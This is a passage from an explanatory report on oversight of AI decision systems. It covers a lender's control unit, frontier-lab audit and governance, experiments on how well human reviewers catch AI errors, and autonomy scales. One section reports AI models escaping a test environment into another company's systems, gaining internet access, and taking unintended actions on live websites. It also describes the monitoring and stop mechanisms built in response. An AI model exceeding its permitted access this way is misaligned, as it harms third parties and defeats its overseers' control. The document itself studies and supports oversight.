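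If the unit is right, and the officers avoid those 40 errors without adding others, the lender is €48,000 a month better off. If the unit is wrong, the lender loses €12,000. The stop is therefore worth ordering if the suspicion has more than a one-in-five chance of being correct. If deciding by hand costs twice as much as a review, which is plausible, the chance has to exceed two in five. An analyst with decent evidence will often reach either level of confidence well before being able to prove anything to the head of lending.

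Stopping the system completely would require officers to make 10,000 decisions by hand, which would take 2,500 hours of work and cost €150,000 a month. This would be worth the cost only if the officers made at least 100 fewer errors than the system. The lender would also have to find the officers.

The lender therefore lets the head of the unit stop the recommendations for an affected group without asking anyone. The stop stays in force until the head of lending and the head of the unit agree, or until the risk committee rules on the dispute. To stop the whole system, the head of the unit also needs the chief risk officer's agreement. The unit can veto the launch of a high-risk system, but the committee can lift the veto.

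Whoever lifts a veto signs a short statement explaining what the unit objected to and why the launch should go ahead anyway. This leaves the final decision with people who can consider the whole business, and it makes overruling the unit slightly uncomfortable. The statement will also be the first thing anyone reads if the system goes wrong. If the committee lifts every veto in the first two years, either the unit is objecting to the wrong things or the committee isn't listening, and internal audit can read the statements to find out which.

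The veto does not solve the problem of shared responsibility. The lender reduces this problem by having one analyst check a system before launch and another monitor it afterwards.

### Staff and budget

About four full-time staff coordinated AstraZeneca's AI governance during 2020 and 2021. The audit took 14 weeks and around 2,000 person-hours, although the auditors ran no technical tests. Mökander and Floridi give these numbers as a rough indication of the work involved.

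The lender has far fewer systems but wants the technical tests, so it also hires four people. One has built credit models, one is good with data, and one knows lending law and reads the complaints. The fourth heads the unit and should be able to do at least one of these jobs in an emergency. If each person costs €100,000 a year, the unit has to prevent 267 wrong decisions a year to pay for itself, or about 22 of the 400 each month. That seems achievable, but the lender should check whether the unit meets this target, since a unit can be busy all year without preventing any wrong decisions.

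Besides their salaries, the analysts need computing time, a licence for the same data the developers use, and some money for outside specialists. The risk committee sets this budget once a year. If the unit had to ask the loan department's IT team for each test run, the loan department would in effect decide how many tests the unit ran.

### Developers of the most capable models

Companies that build the largest general-purpose models must write similar mandates if they sign the EU code. Commitment 8 requires them to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work of managing them, and providing assurance that this work is adequate. These roles closely match the three lines. The assurance role goes to someone like a head of internal audit, who reports to the supervisory side of the board or another independent body and can draw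 on outside assurance "as appropriate". Small companies may leave this role to the board.

Management must also see that these people get enough staff, money and information, as well as the computing power needed to test a large model. The company also promotes a healthy risk culture. The code's examples include anonymous surveys that find staff comfortable raising concerns, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities.

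The code's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these obligations. The code gives those companies a lot of discretion, because it requires only that resources be "appropriate" and lists the signs of a healthy culture only as examples.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) try to define the assurance part more precisely. They discuss what such a function should examine, who should staff it, how often it should report and what it should have access to.

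An audit can examine the model itself, the technical systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, or the governance above it, meaning who decides and who can object. Gomez and colleagues judge that auditing the model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities. It is also the most expensive of the three, delays releases and goes out of date fastest, as people find new ways around the safeguards. A governance audit is cheap and its findings last, but it can miss controls that fail in practice. They cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on paper in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which let attackers in. Auditing all three levels costs the most overall, but a failure at one level can then be detected at another.

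They prefer to staff the unit with an internal audit chief who brings in outside specialists. A purely internal team can keep secrets but looks as if it is judging its own work, while an outside firm looks more independent but needs access to material that could seriously harm the company if leaked. A company can change this arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo, for example, began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

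Auditors customarily visit high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit may be three models out of date. They keep the yearly cycle as a baseline, mainly for governance and stable controls, and suggest quarterly audits for the riskiest areas or after serious incidents. They also suggest quick reviews of six to eight weeks, and continuous automated checks for companies that can afford them.

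Access is the hardest choice, because whatever makes an audit more informative also makes a leak more harmful. A company can give auditors different levels of access, have them work in a secure room, or limit how long they see sensitive files. It can also answer their questions without showing them the evidence. When the independent evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, it relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions. This protects the company's secrets, but the reviewer has to rely on information it can't check, roughly as Gujarat's pollution regulator did before anyone measured the chimneys a second time.

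These designs exist only on paper, and few developers had promised even the basics by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

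Independent oversight was among the weakest areas. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive whose job is risk, G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each, and the other eight companies scored 0%. Seven of the 12 scored 0% for involving internal audit. Most policies also did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto over steps such as pausing development.

These scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with a strong risk officer and a vague policy would score badly. The scoring also involves judgement, and other assessors might be more generous. Still, a company that combined the best governance commitment from each policy would score 75%, against a median of 20%, so most of what a typical policy lacks is something a competitor has already agreed to do.

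### OpenAI's stop order

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards but had no veto. The company's leadership could approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw those decisions. The group consisted of OpenAI leaders. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, after events that summer tested it.

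In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code and models. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives these two events as the reasons for tighter safeguards. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, so a control unit needs a budget for computing as well as salaries.

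OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), which the company published during that pause, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run on a frontier model. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, about the risk a system poses. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

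Two of its later measures resemble clauses in the lender's mandate. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, a model has to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before it is released to the public. The lender's approval clause requires only one review, at launch. An organisation whose employees use a system before customers do should probably have both. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, before any release.

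The second measure is a central stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes a system that connects every research job in which a model produces output, and can halt this output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if Control Room fails, a feature worth copying. If a lender's monitoring breaks down overnight, for example, applications should wait in a queue rather than be decided without oversight.

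The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, however, and reaching that decision can take much longer. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions an earlier alert at OpenAI that did not lead to the expected stop. The company has now removed the human step for one kind of alarm. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that training now runs offline and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop works because internet access is never acceptable during this training and is fairly easy to recognise. Most of a lender's alarms are more ambiguous, so it needs a named person on duty who must either order the stop or write down why not. This is why the lender records the time of the alert.

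These are OpenAI's descriptions of its own controls, and they don't settle the older question about the veto. A review can stop a system only if the reviewers can refuse when the leadership wants to go ahead, which the advisory group could not do under the April 2025 framework.

Other developers have announced fewer changes. Constantin reports that in August Anthropic saw no need to slow down. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

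### Protecting the people who object

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

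An outsider cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company with valuable secrets has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle them, but a company that wanted to get rid of its critics could give the same reason. The staff of any control unit routinely handle sensitive files and often have to discuss them with outsiders, so a manager looking for a breach of the rules will probably find one. Colleagues who see such a dismissal may become more cautious even if it was justified.

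A ban on retaliation doesn't solve this, because the employer will say it is punishing something else. The example in the EU code is also narrow. It concerns information given to "competent authorities", and METR is an independent research organisation, so a conversation with its staff may well not be covered. The code's chairs thought existing legal protection for whistleblowers was too limited, and asked the EU's AI Office to open a dedicated channel for them.

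The lender can list in the unit's mandate the outsiders its analysts may speak to, such as the supervisor and the external auditor, along with the kinds of file they may share and the channel they must use. Analysts then know in advance which conversations are safe and which break a rule. Such a list would have made a dispute like OpenAI's easier to settle, because people arguing about how a conversation was conducted could have referred to rules set beforehand.

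It also takes the judgement away from the managers the analyst has criticised. The lender needs the risk committee's agreement to dismiss or demote an analyst within a year of a written objection, and an outside lawyer chosen by the committee investigates any alleged breach. A manager could wait until the year is over, so the committee also interviews everyone who leaves the unit.

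## Finding out what human reviewers catch

The lender's draft interaction policy is based on two untested assumptions, a catch rate of 50% and a false-override rate of 2%. The control unit should test both before anyone writes rules that depend on them, because these rates determine whether review is worth paying for.

Suppose the reviewers check the 1,000 applications the model is least certain about, which include 200 of its errors. If they correct half of these errors, they save the lender €150,000 a month. They also overturn 16 of the model's 800 correct recommendations, which costs €24,000, and their time costs €15,000, so the lender gains €111,000. If they correct only a tenth of the errors, the lender loses €9,000.

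### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which does research for EU policymakers, ran the experiment closest to the lender's situation. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants, some with AI advice and some without.

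In February 2023 the researchers recruited 528 members of the public as applicants and gave them two tasks. The first task represented a job, and applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. The second represented a loan. Applicants received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and they then chose how much to repay. On average they got 61 sums right and repaid 108 units.

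The researchers used these results to train two kinds of system to predict who would do well. The "generic" systems considered age, education, income, gender, nationality and an "interview" score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems left out gender and nationality, which made them less accurate. In an earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the generic lending system was 92% accurate and the fair one 85%.

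Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair system and 477 had advice from a generic one. The advice gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic the system considered. The researchers told the professionals which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

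Most reviewers made little use of the advice. Even when the system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair and the generic systems equally often.

| | Average repayment to bankers (units) | Average sums by applicants hired |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals alone | 109.1 | 59.1 |
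| Professionals with the generic system | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Generic system's choices | 119.8 | 64.8 |
| Professionals with the fair system | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Fair system's choices | 114.9 | 61.2 |

Working alone, the professionals did about as well as random choice would have, and the advice did not improve their choices. They would have earned more by always following it. The real difference may be smaller than the one in the table, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants on whom to test the systems. Still, an auditor who only counted overrides would have seen the professionals' independence as a good sign, even though it lowered their earnings.

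The advice did affect who got chosen. Working alone, the professionals tended to prefer women to men and Germans to Italians. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic system, male professionals came to prefer men. The generic system also made people less likely to choose Italians, and this shift was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias when working alone. German professionals who used the fair system remained biased against Italians, although the system ignored nationality.

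People mostly ignored the advice but still became more biased by it. Even a weak influence changes the totals if it always favours the same group. The Commission's summaries each stress one half of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasises that they were equally likely to follow fair and unfair systems. Someone who read only the later summary could easily conclude that people do whatever an AI recommends.

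Asking the professionals about their own behaviour revealed very little. Those who said they had relied on the system were no more likely to have followed it. Despite the warning, those with the generic system rated it just as fair as others rated the fair system. So a lender that surveys its reviewers will learn what they believe about their work, which may have little to do with what they catch.

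The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants. Most were happy to let AI process data, but trusted it less to guide decisions. They thought they were better than a machine at weighing an applicant's particular circumstances, though the results above offer little support for this. When their own view of fairness conflicted with their employer's interests, they tended to side with the employer. One German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." They also complained that nobody had told them when to override the system or whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent a profession, but an employer can act on these complaints.

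### When people and AI do better together

Other experiments show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The effect was small, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* puts different tasks on one scale and is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups.

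However, the combinations did considerably better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. So people usually did better with AI's help, but the combined result was often worse than the AI's alone.

The results depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better (0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. The relative skill of people and the AI mattered more. The combination beat both where people were better than the AI alone (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (−0.54).

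Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in photographs. People alone got 55% of the reviews right, and people with the AI got 69%. With the birds, people alone got 81% right, and people with the AI got 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

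This gives the lender a reason to choose which cases its reviewers see. Over all 10,000 applications the system is right 96% of the time, and few loan officers could match that. On the 1,000 applications where it is least certain, it is right only 80% of the time, so a good reviewer has a better chance of improving on its decisions. The pooled results don't show whether reviewers would do so, because they mostly describe performance on whole tasks rather than on hard cases picked out by the system.

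Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the same three researchers have since studied generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and again found that people did better with AI than without it (0.53). In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (by 0.35). Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

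AI agents did nearly all the work for this second analysis, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread some. Such mistakes probably did not produce the main result, because it agrees with the 2024 analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies. Better AI models alone have evidently not made people better at working with them.

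### Errors planted in the work of language models

Researchers measure how many errors people catch by planting errors in an AI's output and counting how many they find. The lender cannot work out from a value of *g* how many errors its reviewers will catch.

Biro and colleagues asked doctors to check AI-drafted messages to patients, and the doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They were about as likely to notice missing information as incorrect information.

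*EduPanel* (2026) reports a better catch rate for experts who checked the verdicts of a system in which three AI agents judge teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, but also with 10% of the correct verdicts. Noticing an error often made no difference to whether they revised their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the system was wrong and 17% where it was right.

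The lender's assumed catch rate of 50% looks only slightly optimistic compared with 44%. False alarms are a bigger problem. If reviewers corrected 44% of the 200 errors but also overturned 10% of the 800 correct recommendations, they would save €132,000 and waste €120,000. Their time would cost another €15,000, so the lender would lose €3,000 a month instead of gaining the €111,000 it expects.

Researchers make optimistic assumptions too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates checks on payments under an American food-aid programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors an AI flags, with 60% and 100% as alternatives. Even 60% is well above what the doctors or the video experts achieved, although reviewers of flagged payments have an easier job than the doctors because they know from the flag that something is probably wrong. The simulation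 includes no measurements of reviewers to support any of these figures.

Planted errors are usually factual mistakes, but a system can also err by being unfair. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI models that preferred candidates of certain races. The participants' decisions mirrored the bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were much harder to influence, but the two experiments differed in their tasks, participants and form of advice, so it is hard to say why.

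### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a technical fault that affected a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016 a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Calls with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home carried a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. The county later discovered that the fault had fed the tool wrong data, making some of the scores wrong.

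De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the calls with understated risk for investigation, but only around 30% of the others. The visits that followed suggest they were right. More than half of the investigated families whose risk the tool had understated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

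Staff were not as good at spotting false alarms. They chose not to investigate 43% of the calls that the tool had flagged by mistake, but they also turned down 34% of all flagged calls. Much of their success with false alarms therefore came from being sceptical of every flag.

The study also treats the recalculated score as the right answer, though a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a family. Many of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones. Even so, the staff, who were handling real calls about children, clearly weren't just accepting whatever score they were shown.

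De-Arteaga and colleagues offer some likely reasons. The staff heard the call and could look up the family's records, which often showed the correct history when the tool did not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people hired afterwards would do as well, and this question is urgent for any organisation whose experienced staff are about to retire.

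### Why reviewers miss errors

The best-known cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. It can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, as airline pilots have done in highly automated cockpits. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice, often after seeing the system make a mistake.

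De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnosis, where a person could in principle know the right answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. A loan decision is a forecast of this kind, which may help explain why the Joint Research Centre's bankers ignored advice that would have earned them money. The lender should therefore worry about its assumed false-override rate of 2% at least as much as about its catch rate.

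Automation bias is also hard to prove, because proving it requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. In hiring, for instance, people may disagree about which outcome is fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony seems to be the only workable proof for now. Planting errors avoids this problem, but only when the right answer is beyond dispute.

A heavy workload can lower the catch rate further. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely more on a system's advice. The lender's 1,000 reviews take 250 hours a month at 15 minutes each. If two people share them and one falls ill, the other has seven and a half minutes per file. Accepting the recommendation is the quickest way to finish a file, particularly if an override requires a written reason, so the remaining reviewer will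 probably finish on time while the catch rate falls unnoticed.

Reviewers may also stop looking for errors because they are rare. Among the lender's 1,000 least certain applications, one recommendation in five is wrong. Among the other 9,000, one in 45 is wrong, so a reviewer would read for more than eleven hours, on average, to find one error. On most days, a reviewer who skims these applications will seem to do just as well as one who reads them carefully.

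*Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when full checking is worth the effort. In its example, checking every line of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses 10 hours, so full checking saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. In a test, an AI reviewer did check more when told that errors were more common, though not quite as the theory predicted. The reviewer caught 48% of the planted errors when it made three of the nine possible look-ups, and all of them when it made all nine. The test involved no people, who also get bored, so it can only suggest how reviewers at a lender would behave.

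A reviewer who has only the information the system used has little basis for correcting it. The Joint Research Centre's professionals saw only the characteristics that the generic system used, and the system had learned from hundreds of applicants how these related to performance. In interviews and workshops, participants said that in real life they would want more information, such as an applicant's CV. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had information of this kind. If the lender's reviewers see only the application form and the model's score, they have to do the model's task better than it does. Telephoning the applicant or reading a bank statement that the model didn't use would give them a chance to find its errors.

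Extra information does not always help. A reviewer can learn about an applicant's plans from an interview, but can also be influenced by an accent or a handshake that has nothing to do with repaying a loan.

Finally, people tend to agree with a system when it confirms what they already think. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants followed the generic system more often when its recommendations matched their own preferences, and overrode the fair system partly to choose the type of applicant they liked. However, participants who preferred a certain type of applicant favoured that type to about the same degree with or without a system's advice.

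A good average can hide this selective agreement. Suppose the lender's model underrates self-employed applicants, and the lender's reviewers also consider the self-employed unreliable. The reviewers might catch half of all errors but almost none of those affecting self-employed applicants. The control unit would see the expected 50% and have no reason to suspect a problem unless it broke the figure down by type of applicant.

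### Green's objection, and a reply

Requiring human reviewers may do harm if they miss so much. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. It defines oversight as a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, as when a judge considers a defendant's risk score.

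The argument is first that these policies assume people can review automated decisions, while most research suggests they can't do so reliably, and second that a safeguard that doesn't work wastes money and makes a faulty system look acceptable. A government agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who is usually a junior employee.

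The same thing could happen at the lender. A member of the risk committee might doubt whether the model should handle self-employed applicants at all, but drop the objection on hearing that a person reviews the uncertain cases. If reviewers catch a tenth of the errors, they correct 20 of the 200 in the cases they review, and the committee has approved a system it would have refused without human review.

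Green's alternative, "institutional oversight", would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then have to review and approve the case before the agency could use the system. Green does not want to abandon human oversight or ban algorithms from government. The EU Policy Lab also recommends relying less on individual overseers and more on clear guidelines, monitoring of outcomes, and data for reviewers on their own performance.

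Defenders of human review can reply that some people do it well and that the conditions that help them are becoming clearer. Allegheny County is one example, and *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides another. It reports a randomised trial (N = 4,681) at a different American child-protection agency, where teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could also consult a risk score, and they did so in at least 73% of these decisions.

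Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the group without it, although the agency investigated the same share of families in both. The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool left them freer to think about recent changes in a family, which the score did not capture. Staff had only minutes for each case, so time pressure need not make review ineffective if the tool removes some of the work.

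But the trial compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not. It shows that an algorithm can help people, but it provides less evidence about whether people correct the algorithm. The law and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate what it would have done. They estimate that it would have done worse than the teams, both in protecting children and in treating groups equally. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a simulation rather than a direct test.

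A second reply is that most experiments gave people no chance to improve. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any such feedback.

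When people received both explanations from the AI and feedback on results, humans and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (*g* of 0.3, though the range of plausible values included zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the two (−0.31). Explanations may help only people who can learn whether to trust them. However, no study in the set randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so the difference may have another cause.

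These replies weaken the first step of Green's argument more than the second. Good review is possible under some conditions, but a policy that merely requires a human in the loop does nothing to create them, so Green's criticism of such policies stands. Both sides also agree that an organisation should first gather evidence on whether its human review works. Green would allow review supported by such evidence, and defenders of human review rely on cases where somebody collected it.

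### From the laboratory to the loan office

Experiments can show that reviewers often fail and suggest why, but they are much less useful for estimating how often reviewers fail in a particular workplace. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks and people researchers choose to study may not resemble practical uses of AI.

The stakes were lower in the Joint Research Centre's experiment than in the lender's reviews. The bankers earned an average of €4.40 for their choices, and nobody lost a home or a job as a result. Each banker made 12 choices, while a reviewer at the lender makes hundreds a month and has a manager, colleagues and a backlog. The participants who joined the workshops found the set-up relevant to their work, but said that some of the characteristics did not suit their profession and that the grades were too crude.

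Participants in an experiment are fresh, know that someone is watching, and may suspect that some of the answers are wrong, all of which should help them catch errors. But they have no time to learn how a system tends to behave, and they usually have less information than they would at work. Real reviewers could therefore do better or worse than the experiments suggest.

Studies of real workplaces avoid some of these problems but are hard to carry out. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study wrong risk scores only because a fault had produced them, since it would be unethical to plant such errors in reports of child abuse. Aylin Caliskan, senior author of the résumé study, has said that real hiring data is "almost impossible" to get because it is sensitive, according to HCAMag. Evidence is also limited in medicine, where trials are routine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical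 medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on doctors who work with language models as preliminary and highly uncertain, and recommends trials in real clinical work.

Loans bring a further difficulty because reviewers get little of the feedback that seems to have helped people in experiments. The hotline staff's decisions led to visits that showed within weeks whether a family needed help. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Long experience reviewing loans may therefore not make reviewers much better at it.

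The lender can keep 50% and 2% as working figures, but its policy should label them as untested until the control unit has measured its own reviewers. Until then, the risk committee should also see a less favourable case, in which reviewers catch a quarter of the errors, the low end of the estimate for the doctors, and overturn 10% of the correct recommendations. Reviewing the 1,000 least certain applications would then cost the lender €60,000 a month more than it saved.

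## Deciding which decisions the system may take alone

Reviewers who miss most errors and overturn sound recommendations make some decisions worse, so the lender should let its system do part of the work alone. The lender has to choose which applications and which steps to leave to the system, because software can collect an applicant's bank statements by itself while a loan officer decides whether to lend.

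### Scales of autonomy

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer rates each function from manual to fully automatic. For deciding, the scale has ten levels. At the lowest, the computer gives no help. Around the middle, it suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At the highest, it decides and acts without regard to the person.

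The lender's system would rate high on the first two functions, since it fetches credit files and estimates risk without help. On the third, it could rate in the middle for uncertain applications and near the top for the rest. On the fourth, it might rate low if an employee still releases the money. The lender can change one of these settings without changing the others.

Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design mainly by how it affects users' workload, understanding of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes are secondary criteria. Loss of skill is easy to overlook at a lender. Loan officers who see only the most unusual tenth of applications may gradually forget what an ordinary one looks like, and they need that knowledge to judge the unusual ones.

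Most guidance for organisations uses a coarser scale, based on what the person does. A person "in the loop" approves each case before anything happens. A person "on the loop" watches the system run and can intervene. At the third level, people only decide whether to use the system and set the limits within which it runs.

### What a single level hides

These labels are imprecise. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, places automated lending on the loop. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) assign loan approval to "human-in-command", by which they mean that a loan officer makes the final decision, but they also write that credit approval typically needs a human in the loop. An auditor who is told only that a lending system is "on the loop"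 still has to find out what the people overseeing it do.

Manheim and Homewood attribute part of the problem to the idea of a single loop that a person is either inside or outside. The idea comes from the strategist John Boyd, who described action as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Scales of autonomy classify systems by who decides and who acts. But critics describe failures, such as losing track of the situation or trusting the machine too much, that mostly arise in orienting, when a person works out what is going on. Two reviewers with the same power to refuse a loan are at the same level on such a scale, even if only one has noticed that the applicant's income is seasonal.

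Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation at work, have similar doubts. They agree with Kaber that models of this kind may not describe what operators of complex systems do, which would explain why the models' predictions often don't match what people observe in practice. They want research to move from artificial tasks to the problems that designers of real workplaces face.

A level is still a convenient way to state who has permission to do what. The lender's policy should also state what the person sees, how long they have and what they can change, because these details determine whether the permission is useful.

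### Severity, reversibility and speed

Poretschkin and colleagues first rate the need for protection as low, medium or high, depending on how far a system limits people's ability to understand their situation or to act. An app that identifies bird calls rates low, one that gives advice based on a user's fitness and eating habits rates medium, and a system that helps decide university admissions without telling the applicants rates high. If the rating is low, the assessor can skip the detailed questions about autonomy. Otherwise, the organisation has to choose a level and justify it.

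A system's level depends partly on whether its decisions can be reversed. In the catalogue, automated lending counts as on the loop only if people can override its decisions afterwards, and otherwise as out of the loop. By this test, one lending model can be at two levels at once. An automated refusal is on the loop because an officer can reopen it, but an automated payment is effectively out of the loop once the borrower has spent the money.

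The time available for a decision also limits the choice. A reviewer can take a day over a loan application, but nobody can check a card payment for fraud while the customer waits at the till. Where people have only a short time to override an output, the catalogue requires that those responsible know exactly what to do. Where they have no time at all, as with the automatic control of a fuel injector, Manheim and Homewood note that engineers set strict limits in advance and let software enforce them. This works if the engineers can specify every situation in which the limits must apply, but not when the system's surroundings change or its range of actions is open-ended.

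The catalogue also covers what would happen if the organisation switched the system off. Could staff take over its tasks at short notice, and could they still do so after years of relying on it? If not, the organisation has the authority to stop the system but cannot do so in practice. The lender already has this problem, because replacing its system would take 2,500 hours of officers' work a month.

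Kandikatla and Radeljić combine such factors in a grid. One axis is how much influence the AI's output has on the decision. The other is the consequences of an error, based on how severe and probable the harm would be and whether anyone would detect the error before it did harm. Scheduling patients' appointments has medium influence and low consequences, so it only needs monitoring. Predicting which students will fail has high influence and medium consequences, so a teacher should check each prediction before acting on it. Loan approval is high on both, so a person should decide.

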